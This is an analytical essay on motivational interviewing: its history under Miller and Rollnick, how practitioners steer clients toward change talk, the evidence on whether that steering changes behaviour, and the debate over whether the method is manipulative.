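# The ethics of directive persuasion in motivational interviewing

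## What is motivational interviewing, and in what sense is it directive?

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation for it. A practitioner uses it with someone who has reasons both to change and to stay the same, such as a heavy drinker who worries about his health but looks forward to his evenings in the pub. The practitioner asks questions and listens in a way that leads the drinker, rather than the practitioner, to argue for the change. The American psychologist William Miller first described the method in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a South African colleague based in Wales. MI began in addiction treatment and has since spread to medicine, social work, schools, probation and sports coaching. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, reports that researchers had described more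 than 1,900 controlled trials involving MI by 2022.

An MI practitioner usually hopes the conversation will lead to a particular outcome, and the client may not notice being steered toward it, because the client is the one who states every reason for changing. Whether this is manipulation depends a good deal on what the practitioner does. The method's developers have written about this ethical question since the 1990s.

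### A break with confrontation

Addiction treatment in the United States around 1980 was often authoritarian and sometimes demeaning. Counselors assumed that people with drinking problems lied to themselves and others, and that treatment had to break down their denial before they could change. In *Conversations about Change*, the opening chapter of their textbook's third edition, Miller and Rollnick (2013) each recall why they came to doubt this. Miller spent the summer of 1973 as an intern on an alcohol ward in Milwaukee. He knew nothing about alcoholism, so he listened to the patients, and he found them open and thoughtful. He later read clinical descriptions of such people as pathological liars, which did not match the patients he had met, and he began to suspect that the treatment was producing the behavior. A drinker who is told that he has a serious problem and must quit will probably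 disagree, and the counselor then takes his answer as proof of denial and presses harder.

At 23, Rollnick worked as a nurses' aide in a center that set out to make clients face their denial. A client the staff considered "resistant" sat almost silent through Rollnick's group one evening, then went out and killed his wife and himself. Rollnick does not claim that the center's approach caused the deaths, but he says that reading Miller's paper some years later made him see how readily professionals blame the people they are supposed to help.

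Miller found similar evidence at his own clinic in New Mexico. He had trained nine therapists to deliver behavior therapy for drinking, and three supervisors rated each of them on empathy. Those ratings accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (a correlation of .82), while the behavioral procedures he compared did not differ in effect. The sample was tiny, and a correlation that large would be surprising in a bigger one, but the result persuaded Miller that the relationship between therapist and client mattered.

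Miller began developing the method in 1982, during a sabbatical at a clinic near Bergen, Norway. The therapists there played their difficult clients, and as Miller responded, they kept interrupting to ask what he was thinking. They asked, for example, how he chose which of a client's statements to reflect. He realized that he had been following rules he had never put into words, and he wrote them up as an informal discussion paper. The editor of *Behavioural Psychotherapy* published it in 1983, although Miller protested that he had no data. One of the reviewers was Rollnick, whom Miller did not yet know. They met in 1989 in Sydney, where they had neighboring offices. By then Rollnick had been teaching the method in Britain, unsure whether he was doing it right. They published their first textbook in 1991.

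### Change talk and sustain talk

Ambivalence means having reasons both for and against a change at the same time. Miller and Rollnick regard it as normal, and as the most common place for people to get stuck. Ambivalent people voice both sides, often in the same sentence. Change talk is what a client says in favor of the target behavior, the change the practitioner steers toward, such as "I need to lose weight for my health." Sustain talk is what a client says in favor of staying the same, such as "I just love to eat."

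A helper who hears this mixture usually wants to put things right, and so argues for change. The client, who already knows those arguments, responds with the arguments against it. Miller and Rollnick draw on a claim from social psychology that people learn what they believe partly by hearing themselves say it. If so, a client who spends an hour defending his drinking to a counselor leaves more attached to it. The client should therefore voice the reasons for change. "Any successful salesperson knows this," Miller and Rollnick add, though the comparison is awkward because they object to the use of their method in selling.

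The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein later helped them to sort change talk more finely. In preparatory change talk, a client speaks of wanting to change, being able to, having reasons to, or needing to. Other change talk is closer to action, as when a client promises to stop, says he is ready to, or reports that he has already poured out his whisky. Sustain talk takes the same forms but favours staying the same. Miller treats the ratio of change talk to sustain talk as a working measure of ambivalence.

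This sorting also changed how the developers thought about resistance. Their colleague Theresa Moyers pointed out that most of what they had been calling resistance was sustain talk, which is one side of ambivalence. They named the rest discord, meaning trouble between the client and the practitioner ("You're not listening to me"). So an MI practitioner does not treat a client's reasons for drinking as a symptom, though she still tries not to draw out more of them.

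### What the practitioner does

Since 2013 the developers have divided MI into four processes. Engaging builds a relationship in which the client is willing to talk. Focusing settles which change to discuss. Evoking draws out and reinforces change talk, and is the part of MI that steers the client. Planning addresses how the client might make the change. The processes overlap, and a practitioner may have to return to engaging at any point.

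Four core skills run through all of them: open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a chapter in a US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration manual for addiction counselors, explains most of them. An open question invites a story, while a closed one gets a yes or no. An affirmation names something the client has done or is good at, preferably in a sentence that begins with "you," because "I am proud of you" turns attention to the counselor. A reflection states the counselor's guess at what the client meant. If a client says he drinks because he is lonely, the counselor considers what "lonely" might mean, says something like "You find it hard to make friends," and waits for him to confirm or correct it. SAMHSA recommends at least two reflections for every question. A summary repeats several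 things the client has said, bringing them together.

A client says far more in an hour than anyone could reflect, so the practitioner has to choose what to reflect. That choice gives the conversation its direction, which none of these skills does by itself.

The practitioner's choice of what to respond to can be small. For example, a man in his forties might say, "I'm drinking more than I used to, and my daughter has started to notice. But those two hours in the evening are the only time nobody wants anything from me." He has offered both change talk, about his daughter, and sustain talk, about his evenings.

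Suppose the practitioner answers, "Your daughter has noticed, and that bothers you." He will probably keep talking about his daughter. "She asked me on Sunday why I was asleep at six o'clock," he says. "I don't want her to remember me like that." That is a new reason for drinking less, more concrete than his first, and the practitioner can then ask what he would like his daughter to remember.

Suppose instead she answers, "Those two hours belong to you." This reply is just as accurate and kind. "Exactly," he says. "If I gave that up, I don't know how I'd get through the week." He is defending the drinking and doubting that he could manage without it, and a question about his week would lead him to say more along these lines.

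Both replies would pass for good listening, and she doesn't tell him what to do in either. She could also combine them in what counselors call a double-sided reflection, saying that the evenings are his only rest and that his daughter has begun to notice the drinking. One half still has to come last, and he may well continue from there. An MI practitioner would normally follow up on what he said about his daughter. She would still acknowledge that the evenings matter to him, since the method calls for an empathic response to sustain talk, but she would not try to elicit more of it. Real clients are less predictable than this invented one, but Miller cites correlational, sequential and experimental studies in which counselors' responses did shift the balance of what clients said.

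### The difference from Carl Rogers

Much of this comes from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centered (later "person-centered") counseling in the mid-twentieth century. Rogers held that people change when a counselor understands them accurately, accepts them unconditionally and is genuine with them. Miller learned reflective listening from a teacher in that tradition. In *Celebrating Carl Rogers* (2014), he describes MI as deeply rooted in Rogers's approach, although the two have developed largely separately.

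MI differs from Rogers's counseling in how the practitioner selects what to reflect. Miller and Rollnick (2009) write in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that the only common guidance in Rogers's approach about what to reflect was to attend to feelings, spoken or unspoken. A Rogerian counselor might have told the man above that he sounded worn out, and then let him lead the conversation. An MI practitioner deliberately listens for change talk, responds to it selectively, and tries over the session to strengthen it and to weaken the client's defense of the status quo. Miller and Rollnick write that Rogers would have found this selective reinforcement anathema.

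In 1966 Rogers's student Charles Truax published findings suggesting that Rogers, too, responded more warmly to some kinds of client speech than to others. If Truax was right, a counselor can steer a client even while intending to be nondirective. That is some defense of MI, since its practitioners at least know which way they are steering. It does not settle whether they should steer, and a counselor who unintentionally favors what interests him has a different responsibility from one who has chosen a behavior and set out to change it.

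### The spirit of MI

In their first workshops, Miller and Rollnick taught techniques, especially for handling resistance, and then watched trainees use them as if to trick clients into changing. Miller blames the teaching, which he and Rollnick decided had left out an attitude they named the spirit of MI. By 1995 they were defining the method by this spirit more than by any technique.

The elements of the spirit of motivational interviewing have changed from edition to edition. *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the first chapter of the fourth edition (Miller and Rollnick, 2023), lists four. Partnership means treating clients as the experts on their own lives. The developers' *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms* (2012) divides acceptance into respect for a person's inherent worth, accurate empathy, affirmation and support for autonomy. Acceptance does not require agreement. Compassion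 is an intention to put the client's well-being first, and has little to do with feeling sorry for anyone. Empowerment, which replaced "evocation," is based on the assumption that clients already have much of what they need, including the right to decide.

The developers added compassion to the list only in 2013. They did so because a practitioner could use some of the same techniques for his own ends, and in the 2023 chapter they acknowledge that people have done this. It is less clear how much protection an attitude offers. In 2009 they wrote that a conversation without the spirit is not MI. In 2023 they reassure beginners that they need not embody the spirit before they start, so long as they are willing to work toward it. One can reconcile the two statements, but under either one a practitioner can use the skills without the attitude, and calling the result "not MI" does not prevent that.

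### From "directive" to "guiding"

The 1991 textbook did not define MI. *What is motivational interviewing?* (Rollnick and Miller, 1995) gave the first well-known definition, a "directive, client-centered counselling style" for eliciting behavior change by helping clients to explore and resolve ambivalence. The 2009 definition omitted "directive" and called MI "a collaborative, person-centered form of guiding to elicit and strengthen motivation for change." The 2013 definition for lay readers called it a collaborative conversation style. The 2023 definition is looser still, describing MI as "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth" in order "to strengthen their own motivation and commitment."

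There was good reason to drop the word "directive", because it can describe either the manner of someone who gives orders or the purpose of someone with an outcome in view. MI was never directive in manner. "Directional" would describe its purpose more exactly, though the word appears in none of these definitions. The developers chose "guiding" instead, and placed it midway between directing, where the helper says what to do, and following, where the helper listens and lets the client lead. The 2013 and 2023 chapters both list verbs for each style, with "steer" under directing and "motivate" and "take along" under guiding.

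Miller and Rollnick compare the practitioner to a guide hired by a traveler in a foreign country, who helps the traveler get where he wants to go without giving orders or trailing behind. The comparison fits a client who has settled on a goal better than it fits an ambivalent drinker, who has not decided whether to make the trip. SAMHSA's answer is that nothing counts as a change goal until the client says so. But Miller and Rollnick write that MI is typically used when the helper sees a beneficial change and the client is reluctant or even uninterested. In 2013 they went further and wrote that for people who see no reason to change, becoming ambivalent would be a step forward. In such cases the practitioner has a goal in mind before the client does.

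The practice seems to have changed much less than the vocabulary. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose (2009) describe the original model of the early 1980s as responding differentially to what clients said, with special attention to their arguments for change. Forty years later, Miller still writes that MI means preferentially evoking and reinforcing change talk. SAMHSA's manual, which draws on the 2013 textbook, still calls MI "more directive" than purely person-centered counseling and tells counselors to avoid evoking or reinforcing sustain talk.

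In one respect, the method has become more selective as the terms used to describe it have softened. The first two editions of *Motivational Interviewing* listed eight strategies for eliciting change talk, including the decisional balance, in which a counselor explores the reasons for and against a choice with equal attention. By 2009, Miller and Rollnick were warning that using it routinely could work against the aims of MI because it deliberately elicits sustain talk. They recommended it mainly for cases where the counselor wants to stay neutral.

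The newest change, the addition of "growth," is the one that might make a real difference. A person wondering what kind of life to lead has many options, and a practitioner who helps her think about them may have no target behavior at all. *Motivational Interviewing in the Treatment of Psychological Problems* (2025), a textbook that builds on the fourth edition, similarly defines MI as helping people who are considering some action to identify their own goals, motivations and plans. Such a conversation could be guiding in the full sense of the travel comparison. The man with the two quiet hours in the evening faces a narrower question, and a practitioner trained on the 2023 edition would still ask about his daughter.

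## How does steering the conversation work, and does it change behavior?

Steering a conversation raises a serious ethical worry only if it changes what the client does. Suppose the practitioner's question about the man's daughter gets him talking about her for half an hour, and he then drinks as much as he would have anyway. The practitioner has influenced the conversation, but it would be hard to say that she has swayed him. Researchers have good evidence that a practitioner can change what a client says, but much weaker evidence that the change in talk is what alters behavior.

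### The proposed causal chain

In Miller's original account, a practitioner responds selectively to what a client says, so the client voices more change talk and less sustain talk. Hearing himself argue for change strengthens the client's commitment to it, and he then acts on that commitment. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose call this the technical component of MI. They add a relational component, the practitioner's empathy and the spirit of MI, which may help clients whether or not the practitioner steers them.

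Miller and Rose treat empathy and steering as compatible explanations of how MI works, and both could contribute. The distinction still matters ethically because a Rogerian counselor can offer empathy without a target behavior in mind. If empathy accounted for all of MI's benefit, practitioners could stop steering without reducing the benefit to their clients.

A counselor can plan the first step of the chain quite closely. *Motivational Interviewing: Moving from Why to How with Autonomy Support* describes a common technique in which the counselor asks the client to rate, from zero to ten, how important it is to him to change. If he says five, she asks why he did not choose three or four, and almost any answer will be a reason for changing. If she asked instead why he did not say eight, he would explain why the change isn't more important to him. She then asks what it would take to reach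 six or seven, and she can ask the same questions about his confidence that he could change.

### Can practitioners change what clients say?

In an early study of this kind of steering, Truax (1966) examined recorded excerpts from one long therapy conducted by Rogers and concluded that the client tended over time to make more of the statements Rogers favored. A single case can't show whether Rogers's warmth caused the shift, because a recovering client will talk differently anyway, and a counselor may warm to the signs of recovery.

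Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational version of a two-session checkup, a client-centered version, or a waiting list. In the checkup, a counselor went over the results of an assessment of the client's drinking. In the confrontational version, counselors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance. In the client-centered version, they listened reflectively and drew out the client's own concerns. The same counselors delivered both versions, so the results don't reflect better counselors choosing one style. Clients in the client-centered sessions voiced about twice as much change talk as those in the confrontational sessions, and half as much of what motivational interviewing's developers then called resistance.

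Drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks across the two styles and stayed down for a year, and the styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The trial had only 42 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It provides evidence about how the styles affected what clients said, but it does not show that the client-centered style changed behavior more. It also does not show whether the client-centered style drew out change talk or the confrontational style suppressed it.

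Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, came closer to isolating the effect of steering. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. Every 12 minutes, the clinician switched between evoking and responding to change talk and carrying out a functional analysis. During the functional analysis, the clinician asked what led up to the drinking and what followed from it, and gave change talk no special response. Each undergraduate served as their own comparison. Change talk made up a larger share of what the undergraduates said when clinicians evoked it, and the share dropped again when they stopped. The difference was large, at 1.19 standard deviations.

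Some of that gap may have come from the comparison condition, since clinicians doing a functional analysis ask people what they get out of drinking. Still, the amount of talk rose and fell with the clinician's behavior within a single conversation, which a client's underlying motivation would not explain.

Two training trials support the same conclusion. Miller and Rose report that researchers randomly assigned 140 clinicians to different ways of learning MI. A book and training videotapes did not improve their skills. Individual feedback and coaching improved their practice beyond what a two-day workshop achieved, and clients of the clinicians who received this extra help voiced more change talk. Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?*, cite a 2017 randomized trial led by Moyers that isolated the technical component more cleanly. Clinicians who learned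 to handle client language as well as the relational skills had a different effect on what their clients said than those who learned the relational skills alone.

The direction of a question or reflection seems to matter more than general good practice. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* analyzed treatment sessions with people who had substance use problems, utterance by utterance. Clients mainly produced change talk after questions and reflections about changing, and mainly argued against change after questions and reflections about staying the same. Change talk followed other speech that the researchers classed as MI-consistent about as often as chance would predict (44 times, against an expected 43). This fits the example of the man with the quiet evenings, where two equally kind replies lead him in opposite directions.

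### Does the talk lead to change?

The evidence for the rest of the chain is mostly correlational. In the 1993 trial, clients who resisted more during the checkup were drinking more 6, 12 and 24 months later, but the amount of change talk did not predict drinking. Miller's team later coded the first 20 minutes of sessions from a trial with drug users and again found no relationship between how often clients voiced change talk and their later behavior. Miller and Rose call this "a problem for the causal chain."

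Amrhein then spent three years rating the strength of each statement in the recordings from the second trial. Earlier coders had only counted statements. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* explains his scale, which runs from +5 for speech that strongly supports cutting down or abstaining to –5 for the opposite. "I swear I will never use marijuana" expresses commitment, while "I want to cut back" expresses only a desire. In the 2003 analysis of 84 clients, strength of commitment was the only language measure that directly predicted drug use. Desire, ability, reasons and need predicted how strong the commitment would be.

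The clients who stayed abstinent over the following year were those whose commitment had grown during the session, and what they said near the end best predicted the outcome. Clients who expressed strong commitment at the start were not especially likely to change. This fits Miller's account well, because it suggests that something in the conversation made a difference.

The finding also came from a second analysis of recordings that had already given a null result. Miller and Rose explain that the team had been looking at the wrong feature of the wrong kind of talk in the wrong part of the session. Amrhein changed all three at once, and a researcher with that many choices will sometimes find a pattern by chance. Later results are mixed. Commitment language predicted gambling a year later in a study of 40 problem gamblers, and it predicted clean urine samples among drug users in cognitive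 behavior therapy. But *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes an analysis of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents in which commitment language predicted nothing. The statements that mattered most there were the rare ones in which a young person said he did not want to change or could not. In a Swiss emergency department, patients' statements about being able to change predicted their later drinking, but their commitment statements did not.

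Even a perfectly consistent correlation would not show that talking about change causes it, as Miller himself points out in a training video, *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*. Motivated clients do better than unmotivated ones, and presumably also talk more about changing. Their talk could then be a sign of motivation they already had.

Miller and Rose doubt that saying the words causes the change, and remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to help. They suspect that an MI conversation can trigger a private event, such as a decision or a shift in how clients see themselves, and that commitment language signals this event. They compare it to a couple's engagement, where the ring and the announcement show that the couple has decided to marry. People can also express commitment without having made a decision. Amrhein's coding took account of slight shrugs and similar cues,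 and clients who shrugged while promising to change were less likely to follow through.

If that is right, getting a client to produce more change talk won't necessarily bring him closer to a decision. It might, because a man who describes in detail what his daughter saw on Sunday has to think about it. But then the practitioner would be influencing him through what he thinks about, and the number of change statements he made would be a poor measure of her success.

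Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes*, found that specific therapist behaviors predicted change talk, both across whole sessions and from one utterance to the next, and that change talk predicted drinking. They also found statistical support for change talk as the link between therapist behavior and drinking. In an earlier analysis of treatment sessions, Moyers had adjusted for how ready clients were to change and how much they drank at the start, and client talk still predicted outcomes. That weakens the objection about prior motivation, though a readiness questionnaire measures motivation only roughly. The earlier analysis also found the same relationship in all three therapies of a large trial, only one of which was based on MI. This could mean that change talk merely reflects motivation, or that people persuade themselves in any kind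 of therapy.

### The links in a meta-analysis

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom had alcohol or drug problems and had not sought treatment. They obtained data from the original researchers for 34 of the 36 samples, which reduces the risk that the analysis missed unwelcome results that had gone unpublished. "MI-consistent" responses include open questions, reflections and affirmations, while "MI-inconsistent" ones include confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice. The behavior measured at follow-up was nearly always a risky one, such as heavy drinking, so a negative correlation in the lower half of the table means improvement.

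| What the researchers measured | What they related it to | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent responses | Amount of change talk | .55 |
| Number of MI-consistent responses | Amount of sustain talk | .40 |
| Number of MI-inconsistent responses | Amount of change talk | Not significant |
| Number of MI-inconsistent responses | Amount of sustain talk | .16 |
| MI-consistent share of the practitioner's responses | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | .11 |
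| Ratio of reflections to questions | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | .03 (not significant) |
| Amount of change talk | Risky behavior at follow-up | –.01 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk | Risky behavior at follow-up | .19 |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | Risky behavior at follow-up | –.16 |
| Practitioner's empathy | Risky behavior at follow-up | –.04 (not significant) |
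| Spirit of MI | Risky behavior at follow-up | –.04 (not significant) |

The two largest correlations are the least informative, because a longer session contains more of everything and a client who feels able to talk will voice both sides of his ambivalence. The shares correct for this and still show both links of the chain, but the links are very weak. A correlation of .11 means that differences in how practitioners responded accounted for about 1 percent of the differences in clients' balance of talk. That balance accounted for less than 3 percent of the differences in later behavior. Multiplying the two correlations, as one would for a simple chain, gives a correlation of about .02 between the practitioner's skill and the client's behavior by this route. Magill and colleagues regard the technical account as broadly supported, but they write that "more must be happening in the MI therapy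 room" than the theory describes.

The first link looks much weaker in the pooled studies than in Glynn and Moyers's experiment. This is probably partly because nearly all the practitioners in the pooled studies were doing MI under supervision and so differed little from one another, whereas Glynn and Moyers compared evoking change talk with not evoking it. The category of MI-consistent responses also includes many that do not steer, such as affirmations and reflections of sustain talk. SAMHSA recommends at least two reflections for every question, but this ratio made no detectable difference.

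Sustain talk predicted behavior, but change talk by itself did not. Practitioners who confronted, warned or advised without permission also heard more sustain talk. If the correlations reflect causes, much of MI's benefit may come from not provoking people into defending what they do. That would make the method less troubling, since few people would object to a practitioner who merely refrains from arguing. However, MI practitioners also try to shift the balance toward change talk, which goes beyond refraining from arguing.

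### How much does MI change behavior?

Trials of MI as a whole give stronger evidence about behavior because researchers can assign clients to it at random, but they can't show which part of MI was responsible. In three early trials, clients entering a substance use program either had a single MI session first or went straight into the program. In each trial, twice as many clients who had the session were completely abstinent three to six months later. In Project MATCH, a nine-site trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of motivational enhancement therapy, which combines MI with feedback from an assessment, did about as well over three years as 12 sessions of either of two other treatments. This is a good argument for the shorter therapy on cost, but a comparison among treatments can't show how many drinkers would have improved without any.

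The effects of MI are modest across the literature. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a 2026 paper on smoking cessation, summarizes the reviews and meta-analyses on substance use as showing "small to moderate and variable effects." An overview of 104 reviews, with searches up to May 2018, graded 128 of 155 meta-analytic results as low or very low in quality. It found moderate-quality evidence of benefit in 11, for outcomes such as binge drinking, and those benefits were small and mainly short-term. The poor quality of most of the evidence is a reason to be wary of recommending MI for so many problems, though it doesn't show that MI fails to help with them.

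In several multisite trials, MI helped clients at some sites but not at others, and some clinicians got much better results than colleagues delivering the same treatment. One meta-analysis found that MI had larger effects when practitioners added it to another active treatment, and another found that its effects lasted longer when they did so.

The most awkward failure was a trial that Miller himself published in 2003 with Carolina Yahne and Scott Tonigan. Some clients in drug treatment had a single session of motivational enhancement therapy, and others did not. Miller wrote the manual and trained and supervised the therapists himself, but the session made no difference to drug use. The recordings that Amrhein analyzed came from this trial, and he used them to look for what had gone wrong.

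About 72 percent of the clients did well, and their commitment to abstinence rose steadily through the session. Among the rest, commitment rose at first, then fell while the therapist presented their assessment results. It recovered when the therapist returned to open-ended MI, then dropped back to zero in the last tenth of the session, when she asked them to agree to a plan. Miller and Rose conclude that these clients were not ready for those steps, but the manual required the therapist to take them. The two groups did not differ on measured motivation or drug use at the start, which gives the explanation some support. However, the developers arrived at it after the trial had failed, and it does not show that a more flexible session would have succeeded.

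Other findings about manuals support this. Forsberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which MI had significantly smaller effects when therapists followed a manual. They also cite a more puzzling meta-analysis, in which trials that measured fidelity (how well sessions followed MI) found smaller effects than trials that did not. To measure fidelity, trained coders rate recorded sessions using a scoring scheme called a fidelity code, because clinicians' estimates of their own skill bear no relation to the coders' ratings. Forsberg and colleagues suggest that the codes may miss something important about doing MI well. It seems at least as likely that researchers careful enough to check fidelity also ran more careful trials, which tend to find smaller effects. In either case, a high fidelity score does not guarantee that clients will benefit.

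### Is MI only common factors?

Some critics think that when MI works, it is because of what psychotherapy researchers call common factors, the things good therapists of every school do. Forsberg and colleagues concede much of this. They cite a review by Miller and Moyers that identified eight skills of more effective therapists, including accurate empathy, acceptance, hope, and giving information and advice. MI has taught seven of the eight from the beginning, and the 2023 textbook added the last, genuineness. But the eight also include evocation, which means drawing out a client's own motivation, so showing that MI consists of common factors would not show that it works without steering.

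The evidence on empathy is surprisingly thin, given how much Miller's early results depended on it. He found a strong correlation at his New Mexico clinic, but Magill and colleagues found almost no correlation in the studies they pooled. They point out that nearly all the therapists in these trials were empathic, averaging 4.3 out of 5, so the trials can't show much about the effect of empathy. They recommend studying it in ordinary services, where therapists vary more. Miller and Rose mention a trial in which practitioners used MI techniques in what seems to have been an authoritarian style, with no effect on behavior. This suggests the techniques are not enough by themselves, but it is only one trial.

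The better test is to keep the empathy and take away the steering. Forsberg and colleagues found three randomized trials that compared MI with a nondirective, person-centered condition in which counselors did not try to evoke change talk:

- In 2001, Douglas Sellman and colleagues found that problem drinkers who had motivational enhancement therapy cut down their heavy drinking more than those who had nondirective counseling.
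- In 2012, Jon Morgenstern and colleagues found that the clients of directive counselors changed faster.
- In 2017, Morgenstern and colleagues ran another such trial and found no difference after eight weeks.

These trials bear more directly on the ethical question than the rest of the literature because they randomize steering and then measure behavior. Two of the three suggest that steering adds something to good listening, but the most recent does not. The Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*, which summarizes a trial comparing two versions of MI with no treatment, says that researchers and clinicians still do not know which components are essential.

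Steering the conversation probably affects behavior for at least some clients, but the average effect is likely to be small. Even with a small average effect, the conversation can change one client's behavior a lot while hardly affecting most others. The practitioner with the heavy drinker cannot know in advance how much he will respond, and she asks about his daughter because she hopes it will change his drinking.

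## What did Miller answer when the method was called manipulative?

*On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994), the third paper in a series headed *Motivational Interviewing*, is Miller's response to critics who had called his method manipulative. In the abstract, he first asks what the word "manipulative" describes, and treats whether the criticism is fair as a separate question.

### The problem of motivation

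Miller begins with what he calls the problem of motivation, in which a therapist sees a problem serious enough to call for change and the person who has it disagrees. Counselors often attribute this to "denial," but Miller thinks the word covers very different things. One client lies about how much he drinks, and another doesn't realize that it is a lot. Others are ambivalent, or resist because they feel pushed. The differences matter ethically. If a client doesn't know how his drinking compares with other people's, telling him is hardly steering. An ambivalent client usually has the facts already, so a therapist who wants him to change has to influence how he weighs them.

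Therapists' responses range from passivity to coercion, and clients vary in how ready they are to change. Miller writes that ethical concerns arise when a response seems not to match the client's readiness. For example, a therapist might say nothing to a man who has no idea that he is damaging his liver, or threaten a man who was about to book himself into a clinic. Miller describes MI as "a middle way between passivity and coercion." The therapist tries to make a client notice that his behavior conflicts with something he values more deeply.

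Being in the middle of Miller's scale is a weaker defense than it sounds, because the scale measures how hard a therapist pushes, and people who complain of manipulation often object to something other than pressure. A con man, for example, neither forces his victim nor leaves him alone, so he would also fall somewhere in the middle.

### What "manipulative" might mean

Calling someone manipulative both describes what she does and condemns it. Miller separates the two. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same habits with money, but only "stingy" is a criticism. Similarly, a critic could describe MI accurately and still be wrong to condemn it. Miller gives three possible descriptions in his abstract: MI effectively alters behavior, it does so in people who have not sought or requested change, and it may operate through processes that are not immediately apparent. He does not say there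 which, if any, he thought was wrong.

Altering behavior does not seem wrong in itself. Every treatment for drinking aims to do it, as does a dentist who talks about flossing. A therapist who tries to trick a client and fails has still treated him badly, which suggests that success is not what makes the trick wrong. Miller's references include Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent young man until the thought of violence makes him sick. The treatment works, but the prison chaplain objects that the man can no longer choose. An MI client can still go home and drink as before, and the method's effects are modest on average. Effectiveness matters mostly because it makes the consequences more serious when something else is wrong.

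Changing people who did not ask to change is more of a problem, and Miller had arguably done this himself. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, he recalls advertising a free "drinker's check-up" for anyone who wondered whether alcohol was harming them, which he and his colleagues tested in their 1993 trial. The people who responded wanted to know about their health, but had not necessarily asked for help to drink less. Still, they came voluntarily, and the check-up was what the advertisement described. A doctor who brings up smoking during an appointment about a sore knee is also raising a change the patient didn't ask for, and few patients would think she should keep quiet.

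Unrequested influence is more troubling when the person can't easily refuse it, or would refuse it if he knew its purpose. A man sent to counseling by a court may have little choice about attending. Miller and Rollnick accept using MI with such clients, partly because they believe it cannot create motivation a person lacks, a claim that needs its own evidence.

The most serious worry is about influence the client does not notice. Plenty of unnoticed influence is harmless. A friend might tactfully wait until after dinner to mention a debt, and nobody would feel wronged if he later explained his timing. But a client might feel wronged on learning that his counselor had kept repeating one half of what he said and letting the other half drop. He may have been relying on her summaries to work out where he stood, and he could have allowed for the slant if he had known about it.

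Examining the three descriptions separately makes the criticism look weaker than it is, because a critic may mean all of them together. Someone who changes what people do, when they haven't asked her to, by means they don't notice, sounds a lot like a manipulator. But that could also describe a good teacher in a compulsory school, so the combination calls for an explanation but doesn't prove that she is doing wrong.

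### Is MI a special case?

Jacqueline Withers, who worked for a National Health Service trust in Dorset, responded in 1995 with *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?* In the abstract, she asks whether the ethical issues in MI differ from those in other psychological treatments, and suggests distinguishing the goals of therapy from the means of reaching them.

Her distinction helps sort out Miller's list. The complaint that a client never asked to change is mainly about the goal, and the complaint that he doesn't notice the process is about the means. A complaint about the means can be valid even if the goal is good. If a therapist lied about a client's liver tests to make him stop drinking, the client might be healthier for it but would still have good reason to be angry.

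*Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity* (Maagaard and Nielsen, 2025) quotes researchers on psychodynamic therapy who think almost every psychotherapy tries to change how clients see themselves, their motives and their goals. If they are right, MI is not unusual in doing so. But it differs from many therapies in its timing. Miller and Rollnick contrast it with cognitive behavior therapy, which gives clients something they are thought to lack, such as a coping skill. A client learning to turn down a drink can see what the therapist is teaching him, and has usually decided to learn it. MI often starts before that decision and tries to influence it.

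Even if every therapy had the same problem, that would not justify MI. Withers's references include Jeffrey Masson's *Against Therapy*, an attack on psychotherapy in general. Someone who agreed with Masson could accept that MI is typical and conclude that the other therapies are manipulative too.

A second commentary, M. Seager's *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts*, was friendlier. Seager thought Miller had persuasively defended MI against the pejorative sense of "manipulative," and traced the dispute to the old conflict between behaviorism and psychoanalysis. That conflict may help explain why psychologists disagreed about MI, but it doesn't show whether clients have grounds for complaint.

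Miller (1995) replied to both commentators in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*. According to the abstract, he argued that it is hard to judge the ethics of a method apart from its goals and the contexts in which people use it. He also hoped that a clearer understanding of why MI works would inform the debate, which he thought concerned psychotherapy more generally.

The point about context seems right, but if nobody can condemn MI without knowing who is using it and for what, then nobody can call it ethical without knowing that either. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) reach a similar position in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice. They note that some writers present MI as inherently ethical because it respects autonomy and avoids coercion. In their view, MI is deliberately directional, so what matters is how consciously practitioners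 influence clients, and toward what ends.

Miller hoped for a clearer account of how the method works, and researchers have only partly provided one. If the conversation changes a client by making him think, it works through his own judgment, but this is less clear if it changes him by having him repeat himself. Researchers cannot yet say how much each process contributes, and how much the hidden processes should worry anyone depends partly on the answer.

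### What practitioners tell clients

A practitioner could respond to the worry about hidden processes by at least describing what she does, even if nobody fully knows why it works. The *Motivational Enhancement Therapy Manual* (Miller, Zweben, DiClemente and colleagues, 1992) includes an example of what a therapist can say at the start of treatment. She tells the client that they will look closely at his situation over four sessions, and that she will give him a lot of information and perhaps some advice. She also says, "I'm not going to be changing you," and that she couldn't if she wanted to, because only he can decide whether and how to change. Then she asks how that sounds. According to the manual, some clients are relieved because they expected a scolding.

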